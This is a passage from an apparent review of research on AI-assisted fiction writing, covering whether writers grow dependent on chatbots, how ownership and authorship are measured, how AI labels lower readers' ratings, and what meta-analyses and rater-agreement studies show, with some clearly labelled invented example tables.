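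The contest also showed that AI doesn't always save time. The sea-creature story took its writer 15 to 30 hours, while the AI story with Mara took less than an hour. The judges had expected mixed stories to take less time than human ones, but many took longer because writers had to refine their requests, correct mistakes and choose among too many options.

Many entrants had never written a story before, and Park believes AI encouraged them to try. If so, AI affects who writes stories as well as how they write them. Experiments that pay people to write can't measure the effect on who writes, because everyone in them writes a story.

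### Taking the AI away

To find out whether AI help changes the writer, researchers have to remove it and compare former users with people who never had it. Two teams did this, but neither had participants write stories.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, had 460 people think of creative uses for everyday objects. For the first three objects, participants either worked alone, saw seven ideas from GPT-4o or saw seven of its strategies for finding their own. They then played the computer game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help. In another experiment, 640 people tried to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". They either worked alone, received GPT-4o's answer or received hints, and then solved two more puzzles without help.

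Former users did worse than people who had always worked alone only if the AI had coached them. Those who had received strategies came up with less original ideas (p = 0.009), and those who had received hints solved 10.6 percentage points fewer of the puzzles (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received ready-made ideas or answers did not differ significantly from people who had always worked alone. The group given strategies also kept producing ideas that resembled one another, while the group given ideas did not.

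Kumar and colleagues warn that AI assistance in general may hinder independent creativity, but their evidence mainly concerns coaching. They acknowledge that the strategies and hints gave people more to read and may have tired them. The experiments lasted 10 to 12 minutes, and the test came just after the game of Snake, so the results could reflect a few minutes of fatigue or confusion rather than a lasting loss of ability.

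In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for much longer. The students listed uses for objects and designed new product features every day for a week. Everyone worked alone on day 1. From day 2 to day 6, 31 randomly chosen students had ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on day 7. In a follow-up survey on day 30, everyone listed uses for another object.

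The table shows the results for the task of listing uses. The novelty score adds up the ratings of all a student's ideas, so it also rises when a student lists more ideas. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between answers.

| Day | Novelty, always alone | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, always alone | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
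| 6 (ChatGPT for one group) | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 (no AI) | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (no AI) | 2.40 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the benefit clearly disappeared once participants no longer had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the former users were no more creative than the other group on day 7 or day 30, but two of their tests found significant differences in favour of the former users. They designed more useful product features on day 7 (p = 0.021) and had more novel ideas on day 30 (p = 0.038), although the day 30 averages in the table are almost identical.

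These differences are weak evidence of learning, because the ChatGPT group already scored slightly higher on day 1 and the researchers ran many tests. The study is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because with about 30 students per group it could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

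The more worrying finding is that the former users' answers still resembled each other on day 30. Liu and colleagues think that using ChatGPT had narrowed the students' thinking. If so, we would expect the effect to be strongest just after they stopped, but the gap in similarity grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30. Each test used only one object, so the difference between the objects may explain the increase. Alternatively, some of the former users may have answered the survey with ChatGPT's help, if they completed it unsupervised.

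### Essays and brain activity

The better-known *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) measured brain activity while 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. Electrodes on the scalp measured how strongly signals from different parts of the brain were connected. The connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group, whose members also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

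Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had always written alone used ChatGPT. The former users showed weaker brain connections in some frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower engagement.

This is weak evidence of dependence. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) note in a comment on the study that the fourth session reused essay topics. No group kept its usual tool while writing on a repeated topic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. They estimate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people. They also say that weaker connections could reflect attention, strategy or motivation, and they find no strong evidence that ChatGPT harmed performance.

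Chatbot users had difficulty quoting their essays because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences written for them. The quoting test therefore partly measures who wrote the essay. On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers caution that their findings may not apply to tasks other than educational essays.

### Better stories, better writers or dependent writers?

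Discussions of AI help often mix up three claims, and each needs a different comparison:

- **The assisted story is better.** Readers prefer stories written with AI to stories written without it.
- **The writer has learned.** After using AI, people write better unaided stories than they would have without that experience.
- **The writer has become dependent.** After using AI, people write worse unaided stories than they would have otherwise, or become less willing to write without it.

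In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) similarly distinguish what AI adds to people's work from what it may take away from their abilities, and argue that current debate focuses too much on the additions. Most experiments on stories test only whether the assisted story is better.

A fall in scores when AI help ends does not prove dependence, since losing any useful tool will lower them. An experiment on stories could separate the three claims by randomly assigning writers to three groups for two months. One group would write a story every week alone, another would write one every week with a chatbot, and the last would write none. Everyone would write unaided stories before and after. The results might look like this, with invented creativity scores out of seven:

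| Group | Before, unaided | During the two months | After, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes alone | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Writes with a chatbot | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Writes no stories | 4.0 | – | 4.1 |

The chatbot improves the stories by 0.7 points while people have it. Their scores then fall by 0.7 when they lose it, which looks like dependence. But the lasting effect of AI is the difference between the groups' improvements in unaided writing:

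$$L=(\bar{Y}_{\text{AI, after}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{AI, before}})-(\bar{Y}_{\text{other, after}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{other, before}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is a group's average score. *L* is +0.2 when the comparison group wrote no stories and −0.2 when its members wrote alone, so people learned something from writing with the chatbot, but less than they would have from writing alone. If the chatbot group had scored 3.8 at the end, below the group that wrote nothing, that would be evidence of lost ability.

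The group that writes nothing is therefore essential. Kumar and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, compared AI users only with people who had practised alone, so even a clear deficit among the AI users could mean that they had missed some practice, not that AI had damaged a skill they already had.

Researchers should supervise the unaided tests and hold them twice, once soon after the two months and again several months later, to see whether any difference lasts. Each test should include more than one story, because the Oregon State scores show that a single scene reveals little about a writer. Judges should read all the stories in mixed order, without knowing which group or date each came from. Researchers should also measure how alike each group's unaided stories are, in case people continue to write like a chatbot after they stop using it.

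Such an experiment would need about 393 writers, in three groups of 131, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two of the groups. This assumes that writers' scores before and after correlate at 0.5. If writers dropped out at the same rate as in the Oregon State study, the experiment would have to start with about 500.

Unaided scores would not detect one kind of dependence, in which people write as well as ever but no longer want to write alone. Researchers could measure this by offering everyone a choice between paid writing jobs with and without AI, both before and after the two months. Li, Liang and colleagues offered such a choice at a single point in time. If the chatbot group became willing to give up more pay for AI help than the other groups, its members would have come to value the help more. The reason might only be that they had become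 better at using it, so the researchers should also ask everyone to write a story with the chatbot at the end.

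## Studies of who counts as the author

A writer can welcome a chatbot's help and still feel that the finished story belongs to someone else, or to nobody. Researchers call this a question of authorship, but they measure different things. Some ask writers how strongly a text feels like their own (*felt ownership*). Some count how many words came from the person and how many from the model, as Jo and Raghavan did with their adoption score. Others ask readers how much credit the writer deserves. Lawyers ask who, if anyone, holds the copyright.

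### One story, four answers

Suppose Nadia plans a story about the night-bus driver who finds a birthday card on the back seat. She bases him on her father and spends an evening on a 150-word plan, in which the card turns out to be from a daughter he hasn't seen for years. A model turns the plan into a 300-word story without reusing any of her phrases, and she then changes 30 words. The results might look like this:

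| Meaning of authorship | Invented result for Nadia's story |
|---|---|
| Felt ownership | 85 out of 100, because the driver and the plot came from her own life |
| Share of the text | 10%, because the model wrote 270 of the 300 words |
| Credit from readers | 5 out of 9 if they know how she wrote it, 8 if they don't |
| Copyright in the US | Probably covers her plan and perhaps her changes, but not the model's sentences |

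All four results can be right at once, and one can change without the others. If Nadia had borrowed the plot from a film, she would probably feel less ownership, but she would still have written 10% of the words.

The last row follows the US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability. The Office concluded that prompts alone, even when revised many times, do not give people enough control over current models' output to make them its authors. People can hold copyright in their own writing where it remains recognisable in the output, and in sufficiently creative changes to AI text or arrangements of it. The Office decides this case by case.

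### Longer prompts and a tiresome slider

Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, have studied how much people feel a story is theirs when they write only the prompt. In their earlier experiment, they set the length of the prompt, from 3 to 150 words, and a model wrote the story. People felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, probably because they had thought harder and supplied more of the plot.

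Most users would not put up with a strict minimum length, so Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, allowed short prompts but made them tedious to send. A gauge filled up as people typed and was full at 150 words. To send a shorter prompt, they had to fill the rest of the gauge, either by holding down the submit button for up to 60 seconds or, in another version, by moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 15-word prompt, for example, required 203 slider movements.

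Each of the 29 participants wrote three prompts for stories about given nouns, one with an ordinary button and one with each of the two gauges. GPT-4.5 wrote the stories. Participants then answered four questions about ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

A second experiment with 30 new people added AI-generated questions, such as how two characters had become friends, that appeared whenever someone stopped typing. The table shows medians from both experiments.

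| Measure | Ordinary button | Holding the button | Moving the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Felt ownership (0–100) | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Words in prompt, with AI questions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Felt ownership, with AI questions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

In both experiments, people felt significantly more ownership with either gauge than with the ordinary button. The effect size is Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everybody ranks the three conditions in the same order and 0 if their rankings show no agreement:

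$$W=\frac{\chi^2}{N(k-1)}$$

Here *χ²* is the result of the significance test, *N* is the number of people and *k* is the number of conditions. The effect is modest in both experiments. It is 0.24 in the second. For the first, the paper prints 0.13, but its own figures give 9.95 / (29 × 2), or 0.17. The printed value matches the one for a different measure in the same table, so it is probably a copying error.

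The increases in ownership may also be partly an effect of practice. Everyone used the ordinary button first, because Joshi and Vogel reasonably feared that people who had used a gauge would go on writing long prompts without it. As a result, people had always written at least one story before they tried a gauge, and they may have become more engaged in the task. Testing a group that used the ordinary button three times would show how much ownership rises without a gauge.

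Joshi and Vogel also conclude that the AI questions lengthened prompts without further increasing ownership. The claim about ownership is weakly supported. Median ownership was higher with the questions in all three conditions, by 11, 18 and 2 points. None of these differences was significant, but each comparison was between two groups of about 30 people, too few to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation.

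### Effort feels like ownership

Moving the slider adds nothing to a story, which makes it the most useful part of the experiment for interpreting other studies. One participant still reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". In the first experiment, felt ownership correlated more strongly with how mentally demanding the task was (0.50) and with effort (0.42) than with the length of the prompt (0.28).

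These correlations fit the participant's remark, but they don't prove that effort creates the feeling, since people who care about their story may both try harder and feel more attached to it. If two people send the same 15-word prompt and get the same story, the one who had to move a slider 203 times may well feel more like its author. Both contributed the same amount to the text, so a felt-ownership score doesn't measure how much a person contributed.

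People's public claims of authorship can also differ from their feelings of ownership. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which an AI assistant helped people write postcards. When the assistant wrote the whole message, people felt little ownership of it but didn't name the AI as the author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

Writers' sense of ownership is not a guide to the quality of their writing. According to Joshi and Vogel, paragraph suggestions in Dhillon and colleagues' experiment reduced writers' sense of ownership more than sentence suggestions did, but were associated with better-rated essays.

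### A place to type

Joshi and Vogel's participants could not edit the story once the model had written it. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) tested whether people feel more involved when they can edit the story. They built a tool with a chat window beside a document that both the person and the model could write in.

Twenty-three visitors to the Powerhouse Museum in Sydney in June 2023 wrote short science fiction stories set after 2050. The researchers assigned 11 of them to a tool with a shared document and a chat window, and 12 to a version with only the chat window. Afterwards, everyone rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

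People with the shared document agreed more that the story contained words they had written and that they had felt immersed in the task. People with chat alone agreed more that the AI had done most of the work. The groups differed little on nine of the 13 statements, and none of the 13 differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations. The abstract mentions none of this and presents the higher sense of contribution as a finding "across two user studies", but the second study had no chat-only group. Its 25 participants compared the tool with their memories of ChatGPT and similar products.

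The difference in the answers about wording is also close to inevitable, because people who can type into a story will put more of their own words in it than people who can only send requests. It mainly shows that visitors used the document.

The written comments are more informative than the scores. A visitor who had only the chat window said of the story, "It does not feel like my work, even though I gave all the ideas." Nadia, who also supplied the ideas and left the sentences to a model, might have said the opposite about hers. A visitor with the shared document wrote a simple story, asked the AI for bigger words and more description, and then found that "the style of the writing no longer feels like mine". So writers can feel that the plot is theirs but the style is not, and a single question about whether the text is "yours" would not separate the two.

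In the second study, the model could change individual words in the document, and one participant was unsure which parts were their own. Others asked for the AI's changes to be highlighted.

### What professionals mean by their own voice

For *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers about authenticity. Each wrote two short passages, one with ordinary GPT-4 and one with a version given samples of the writer's own work to imitate. The researchers randomised the order and explained the difference only at the end.

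Scholars usually call a creative work authentic if it comes from a known source, fits the category it claims to belong to, or expresses what its maker really thinks. The writers cared more about the process of writing. They believed a voice comes from working out what they want to express and drawing on their own lives to express it. On this view, a paragraph that would be authentic if a writer had struggled to write it could be inauthentic if she had been given it ready-made, even in her own style.

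This limits how much a better imitation of a writer's style can help. The writers liked the personalised version, but they wanted personalisation to help them develop as writers and to do more than produce text. A model that copied Nadia's style perfectly would solve the museum visitor's problem with the bigger words but would not solve this one.

The 80% and 20% in the title also reflect a writer's sense of how the work was divided. Someone who planned a story, rejected four drafts and accepted the fifth could sincerely give that split even if the model wrote every word.

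Hwang and colleagues also surveyed 30 keen readers, who were less concerned than the writers. The readers could not distinguish the AI-assisted passages from the writers' unaided work, and they were curious to see what AI might add. This sample is too small to represent readers in general, and people who are curious about AI-assisted writing may still enjoy a particular story less once they know AI was involved.

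### How people divide the credit

Readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment gave writers less ownership of their stories when they learned that the writers had received AI ideas. The experiment doesn't show whether readers objected to AI or to help of any kind, because none of the writers had a human helper.

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people to consider a fictional author who gets help with a short novel. They varied the amount of help (low, medium or high) separately from its source (a person or an AI), which made six versions of the scenario.

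The more help the author received, the more it affected how people judged the author's claim to have written and created the book, and the author's responsibility for it. Whether the helper was a person or an AI made no clear difference. With about 300 people for each kind of helper, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, so a large penalty specific to AI is unlikely. This suggests much of the discount in Doshi and Hauser's experiment was for having help at all, though their readers saw actual stories and these participants only read about one.

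People gave a human assistant more credit and responsibility than an AI that had provided the same level of support. Together, the two results imply that when an AI replaces a human assistant, some of the credit goes to no one. Suppose an author who gets heavy help from a person receives 40 points of credit and the assistant receives 50. With an AI, the author would still receive 40, but the AI might receive only 20, and no one would receive the other 30. Because credit is not a fixed sum, we can't work out how much people think AI contributed by subtracting the author's credit from 100.

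Participants also thought it more important to disclose help from a person than help from an AI. They may have been thinking about fairness to the helper, since a person whose help is hidden loses recognition they have earned. The experiments on labels are more directly relevant to a different concern, that readers may feel misled when a chatbot's help isn't disclosed.

### ChatGPT stories with a human label

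Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran three experiments for *Bot or not*, published in 2026 in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. They took three human-written stories from literary magazines and collections and used ChatGPT to produce three more on similar themes.

In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that the story was written by a person or by an AI. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that each person read all six, but the other accounts describe one story per reader.

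ChatGPT's stories received higher average ratings than the human-written ones, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement according to Il Foglio. Readers also rated a story higher if they believed its author was human, regardless of who wrote it. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT stories labeled as human-written. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) leads with this result.

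The finding about labels is more reliable than the finding about authors. Over 1,600 people saw a randomly chosen label, but the comparison of authors used only three pairs of stories. Even if ChatGPT had won all three, that would be weak evidence, because one side or the other would win all three by chance a quarter of the time. Three different human stories might also have done better.

In the other two experiments, people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the one written by a person. In the Russian news report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, Darth Sahara (2026) writes that 39.93% of 424 people chose correctly in one experiment and 51.97% of 481 in the other. The Star mentions only the lower figure. Across both experiments, about 46% of answers were right.

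The 40% score is odd, because people who noticed no difference between the stories would have been right about half the time. With 424 people, a score that low is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by assuming that the story they preferred was the human one. Familiarity with fiction didn't help people choose correctly, but experience with AI did.

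### How large the label effect is

In 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports these experiments, provides the best estimate of the effect. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

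The researchers tried several ways to reduce the drop, but none worked reliably. One experiment, described in an *Online Appendix*, tested whether the label mattered more for writing that seemed more human by having 1,440 Americans read ChatGPT poems written in either the first or the third person. Other experiments gave the AI human qualities or presented the work as a collaboration.

A small experiment could miss a 6% drop, which may be why *Know Your Author* found no reliable effect of labels on short fiction. The effect may also depend on genre. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. If this holds more widely, a single average would obscure differences between genres.

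### What a lower rating measures

An invented set of ratings, with effects of roughly the reported sizes, shows what labels can and can't reveal:

| Story | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| By ChatGPT | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows how readers respond to different texts under the same label, and comparing the two columns within a row shows how they respond to different labels on the same text. Because the text is the same across a row, the drop of 0.3 must come from what readers believe about AI or want from a story.

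Both stories score 5.0 when they are labeled correctly, because the readers prefer ChatGPT's text but also prefer a human author. A magazine that published them that way might wrongly conclude that readers had no preference. If its AI stories instead scored lower than its human ones, the magazine couldn't tell whether the writing or the label was the cause. Researchers therefore have to put false labels on some of the stories.

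Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can change how they judge it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, used short passages rewritten in different styles, modeled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), 556 people judged which of two texts captured a style better, and the researchers sometimes swapped the human and AI labels. Evaluators treated the same feature as a strength under one label and a weakness under the other. For example, they might call an odd phrase daring if they thought a human wrote it, but a malfunction if they thought a machine did.

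Expectations of this kind could explain part of the drop, because a reader who expects clichés from AI will look for them. Values probably explain some of it too. In the 16 experiments, readers who believed AI was involved also found the work less authentic, and the researchers think this is why they liked it less. They did not randomise perceived authenticity, so their mediation analysis leaves doubt about whether it caused the lower ratings. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label, which would be hard to explain if the label only revealed faults in the text.

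Readers can rate a story lower without losing interest in it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, then asked what they would pay to finish it. The AI label lowered their ratings but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would pay.

Justin Berg, one of the researchers behind the 16 experiments, calls the drop a bias. Whether that is fair depends on what readers are asked. If they are asked how well written a story is, giving the same sentences a lower mark because AI wrote them is a mistake. If they are asked how much they enjoyed it, their answer can legitimately depend on who wrote it. Many people would enjoy a love letter less after learning that a chatbot had written it, without misjudging the prose.

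## Pooled results and checks on the measures

Most of these experiments are small. A **meta-analysis** tries to get a more precise answer by converting many studies' results to a common scale and averaging them. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this for 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Some studies tested AI alone and others tested people working with it, so there are three averages. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, in which case 50 in 100 would mean no difference.

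| Comparison | Effects (studies) | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, AI alone against people alone | 100 (21) | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) | 48 in 100 AI pieces would beat the average human one |
| Creativity, people with AI against people alone | 21 (12) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) | 61 in 100 assisted pieces would beat the average unaided one |
| Diversity, people with AI against people alone | 6 (4) | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) | 19 in 100 assisted pieces would stand out from their group more than the average unaided one does |

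The first difference is not statistically significant. The second is small, and leaving out any one of certain results makes it non-significant. The third is large but based on very little evidence.

### What went into the averages

Holzner and colleagues gave each effect this weight:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here *vᵢ* is the uncertainty of effect *i*, which is smaller in bigger experiments, and τ² is how much the true effects differ between settings. When τ² is large, every effect counts about equally, almost regardless of *vᵢ*, so a paper that contributes many effects can dominate the average. In the comparison of AI alone with people, a 2024 paper by Sun, Yuan and colleagues supplied 52 of the 100 effects. Holzner and colleagues checked that no single effect drove the result, but removing effects one at a time does not show what would happen without all 52.

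The results also varied enormously. The I² statistic, the share of variation between results that chance does not explain, was between 94% and 99% for all three averages. A prediction interval shows what this means for the next experiment:

$$\hat g\pm t\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

The average effect of 0.27 for people with AI is a poor forecast for any particular task. The between-study variance (τ²) is 0.326 and the standard error of the average is about 0.13, so the true effect in a new setting could lie between about −0.95 and +1.50. On the same figures, AI help would lower creativity in roughly a third of settings.

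Only nine of the 28 pooled studies included creative writing, and at least four of those used short stories. Among the 12 studies of people working with AI, only four involved creative writing. Their average effect was 0.05, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.51, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Three of the seven effects in that average come from McGuire and colleagues' poems. The search required a word such as "creative" or "idea" in the title, so it missed the experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues and by Hosanagar and Ahn.

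A more serious problem with the diversity figure is that one of its six effects comes from a study in which nobody wrote with AI. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared stories by people with stories by models, so it can't show how AI help affects diversity. Its effect may also be the outlier that Holzner and colleagues report as their fourth effect, since it comes fourth if the effects follow the identification numbers in their table. Without the outlier, the average shrinks from −0.86 to −0.66. Two of the other five effects come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, both measured against the same unaided group, and the remaining three concern business and research ideas. The pooled figure therefore adds no evidence about AI-assisted stories beyond that experiment.

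Much of the rest of the literature is about product ideas, which differ from stories in ways that probably matter. A product idea is a few lines long and contains little beyond the idea itself. A story also needs a voice, a sequence of events and an ending, which its premise doesn't supply. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) judged products for college students by whether people said they would buy them, and found AI ideas seven times as likely as human ones to reach the top tenth. There is no equivalent of purchase intent for a passage in a short story. In the meta-analysis, people with AI gained 0.74 on product ideas and 0.05 on creative writing. The gap is only about 1.8 times its standard error, so it justifies caution about pooling the two tasks but doesn't prove that they differ.

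### Newer meta-analyses

More recent reviews found both effects in the same direction but differed on their size. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combined 44 studies of people with and without AI and estimated the benefit at 0.54, twice the earlier figure. There were signs that studies finding no benefit were less likely to be published. Non-experts gained more than experts.

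*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found a small loss of diversity. Its three-level analysis treats effects from the same study as related, so a paper with many measurements does not count as many independent papers. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the loss as 0.334 standard deviations, well under half of the 0.86 in the earlier review. With a loss of that size, about 37 in 100 assisted pieces would stand out more than the average unaided one, compared with 19 in 100 under the earlier review's figure.

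I would trust the smaller number more because it is based on ten times as many effects, but it isn't specific to fiction. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that writing was one of four groups of tasks and that the loss was greatest for generating ideas under specific constraints. The review found no strong evidence that writing differed from visual art or from open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip.

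*Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* also found no significant difference between AI working alone and people, across 115 effects from 17 studies. A few studies with very large effects had made AI ideas look more original at first.

### Recalculating one paper from its raw data

Any mistakes in the papers a meta-analysis combines also carry over into its results. Lee and Chung's 2024 paper on ChatGPT and creativity supplied six of the 21 effects for people working with AI in the review by Holzner and colleagues. It also supplied six of the seven effects for laypeople, so the finding that laypeople gain most from AI depends largely on that one paper.

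The Institute for Replication, which checks published research, released a recalculation but commissioned no new experiment. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the original code on the original data for all six experiments and got the published results. They also wrote new code for two of the experiments, and the results matched again. They found two minor coding errors and a typing error in a table, none of which changed the conclusions.

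They could do this only because they had the original code. The paper didn't describe some of the data-cleaning steps and some of the reasons for excluding participants, so someone with only the raw data would have had to guess. Doshi and Hauser posted their data and code, but rebuilding their results from scratch requires access to OpenAI's paid service, because the similarity scores depend on it.

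Recalculation catches arithmetic errors, but it can't repair a biased measure or show whether new writers, new readers or a new model would produce the same result. Prochazka and colleagues added one analysis of their own, which found almost no correlation between the time ChatGPT users spent in one experiment and how creative their answers were (r = −0.079). They conclude that human effort adds nothing to ChatGPT's contribution. That conclusion is too strong, because the p-value implies a group of about 90 people, which leaves a modest positive correlation possible, and because people may take longer when they are stuck.

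### Do readers agree with one another?

Readers agree moderately well about stories, though agreement varies with the readers and the stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues asked 60 people and 60 AI models to write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience rated stories as experts, and 96 members of the public also rated stories, with five reading each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 among the experts, depending on the question, and from 0.43 to 0.71 among the public.

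Other studies fit this range. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on the better of two stories 77% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on teenagers' essays, poems and stories. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports that literary experts agreed more about Spanish microfiction by an experienced author than by an emerging one.

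Averaging over several readers cancels out much of the disagreement. If two readers' scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* readers is

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.3, four readers give a reliability of 0.63 and ten give 0.81. Random disagreement between readers doesn't favour either group of writers, so it doesn't bias the difference between their average scores. But it widens the spread of scores, and Hedges' *g* is that difference divided by the spread. A true effect of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.40 with four readers per story and 0.45 with ten. Standardised effects from experiments with few readers are therefore likely to be too small, which may explain some of the variation in the meta-analyses.

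Low agreement can reflect real differences in how people interpret a text rather than noise, according to an argument cited in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026). Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, had 115 people each read one of 12 AI stories. Readers mostly agreed about the stories with the highest creativity scores but disagreed about those with middling averages. A story that averages 4.5 out of 7 may therefore be one that half its readers loved. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a story can only average near the top of the scale if most readers score it highly.

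Sathya and colleagues also asked for a creativity rating both before and after eleven detailed questions about the story. Ratings of the coldly factual stories rose by 0.30 points, and those of the melancholy ones fell by 0.21. These shifts are small and come from small groups, but they are about as large as many of the effects in this field, so the order of questions could affect a study's results.

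### Experts and the public can reverse the ranking

In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, experts and the public disagreed about whether people or AI wrote the more creative stories. The judgments of three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) agreed with the public's.

| Judges | Human stories, creativity (1–5) | AI stories, creativity (1–5) | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
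| 96 members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

On a five-point scale, one panel rated the human stories more than a point higher than the AI stories, and the other rated them more than a point lower, so choosing the other panel would have reversed the study's conclusion.

The expert panel had only two members, who had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each story. They were nearly always right, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their marks. But recognition alone can't explain the whole pattern, because members of the public also usually guessed correctly and still gave the AI stories higher marks.

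Mixing human and AI stories may also make the experts look more consistent than they would be elsewhere. If both gave every human story a 4 and every AI story a 2, they would agree perfectly without distinguishing one human story from another. In an experiment on AI help, where every story has a human author and the differences are subtler, the same two experts might agree much less.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same divide in five earlier collections of stories and film synopses. They modelled the preferences of each of 101 readers from features such as sentence length and changes in mood. The analysis then sorted the readers into two groups without using their backgrounds. One group, mostly laypeople, put more weight on readability and elaborate sentences, while the other, mostly experts, put more on themes, rhythm and shifts of feeling.

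Laypeople preferred the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons in one collection, and experts preferred it in 2.2% of comparisons in another. Much of the gap could come from differences in the texts. The lay readers compared a small model's text with text by ordinary writers, while the experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the **Torrance Test of Creative Writing**, which adapts a long-established psychological test of creative thinking to assess finished stories. Experts judge each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers assessed 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professional ones.

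This is valuable as history because it showed how far the models of 2023 were from the best published fiction. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot helps an amateur, because an amateur's unaided story might also fail most of the tests.

Experiments on AI help mostly use members of the public as readers. If the difference between lay and expert readers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study is typical, those experiments found a larger benefit than they would have with expert readers. Whether that is an error depends on the stories' intended audience.

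### Length and polish

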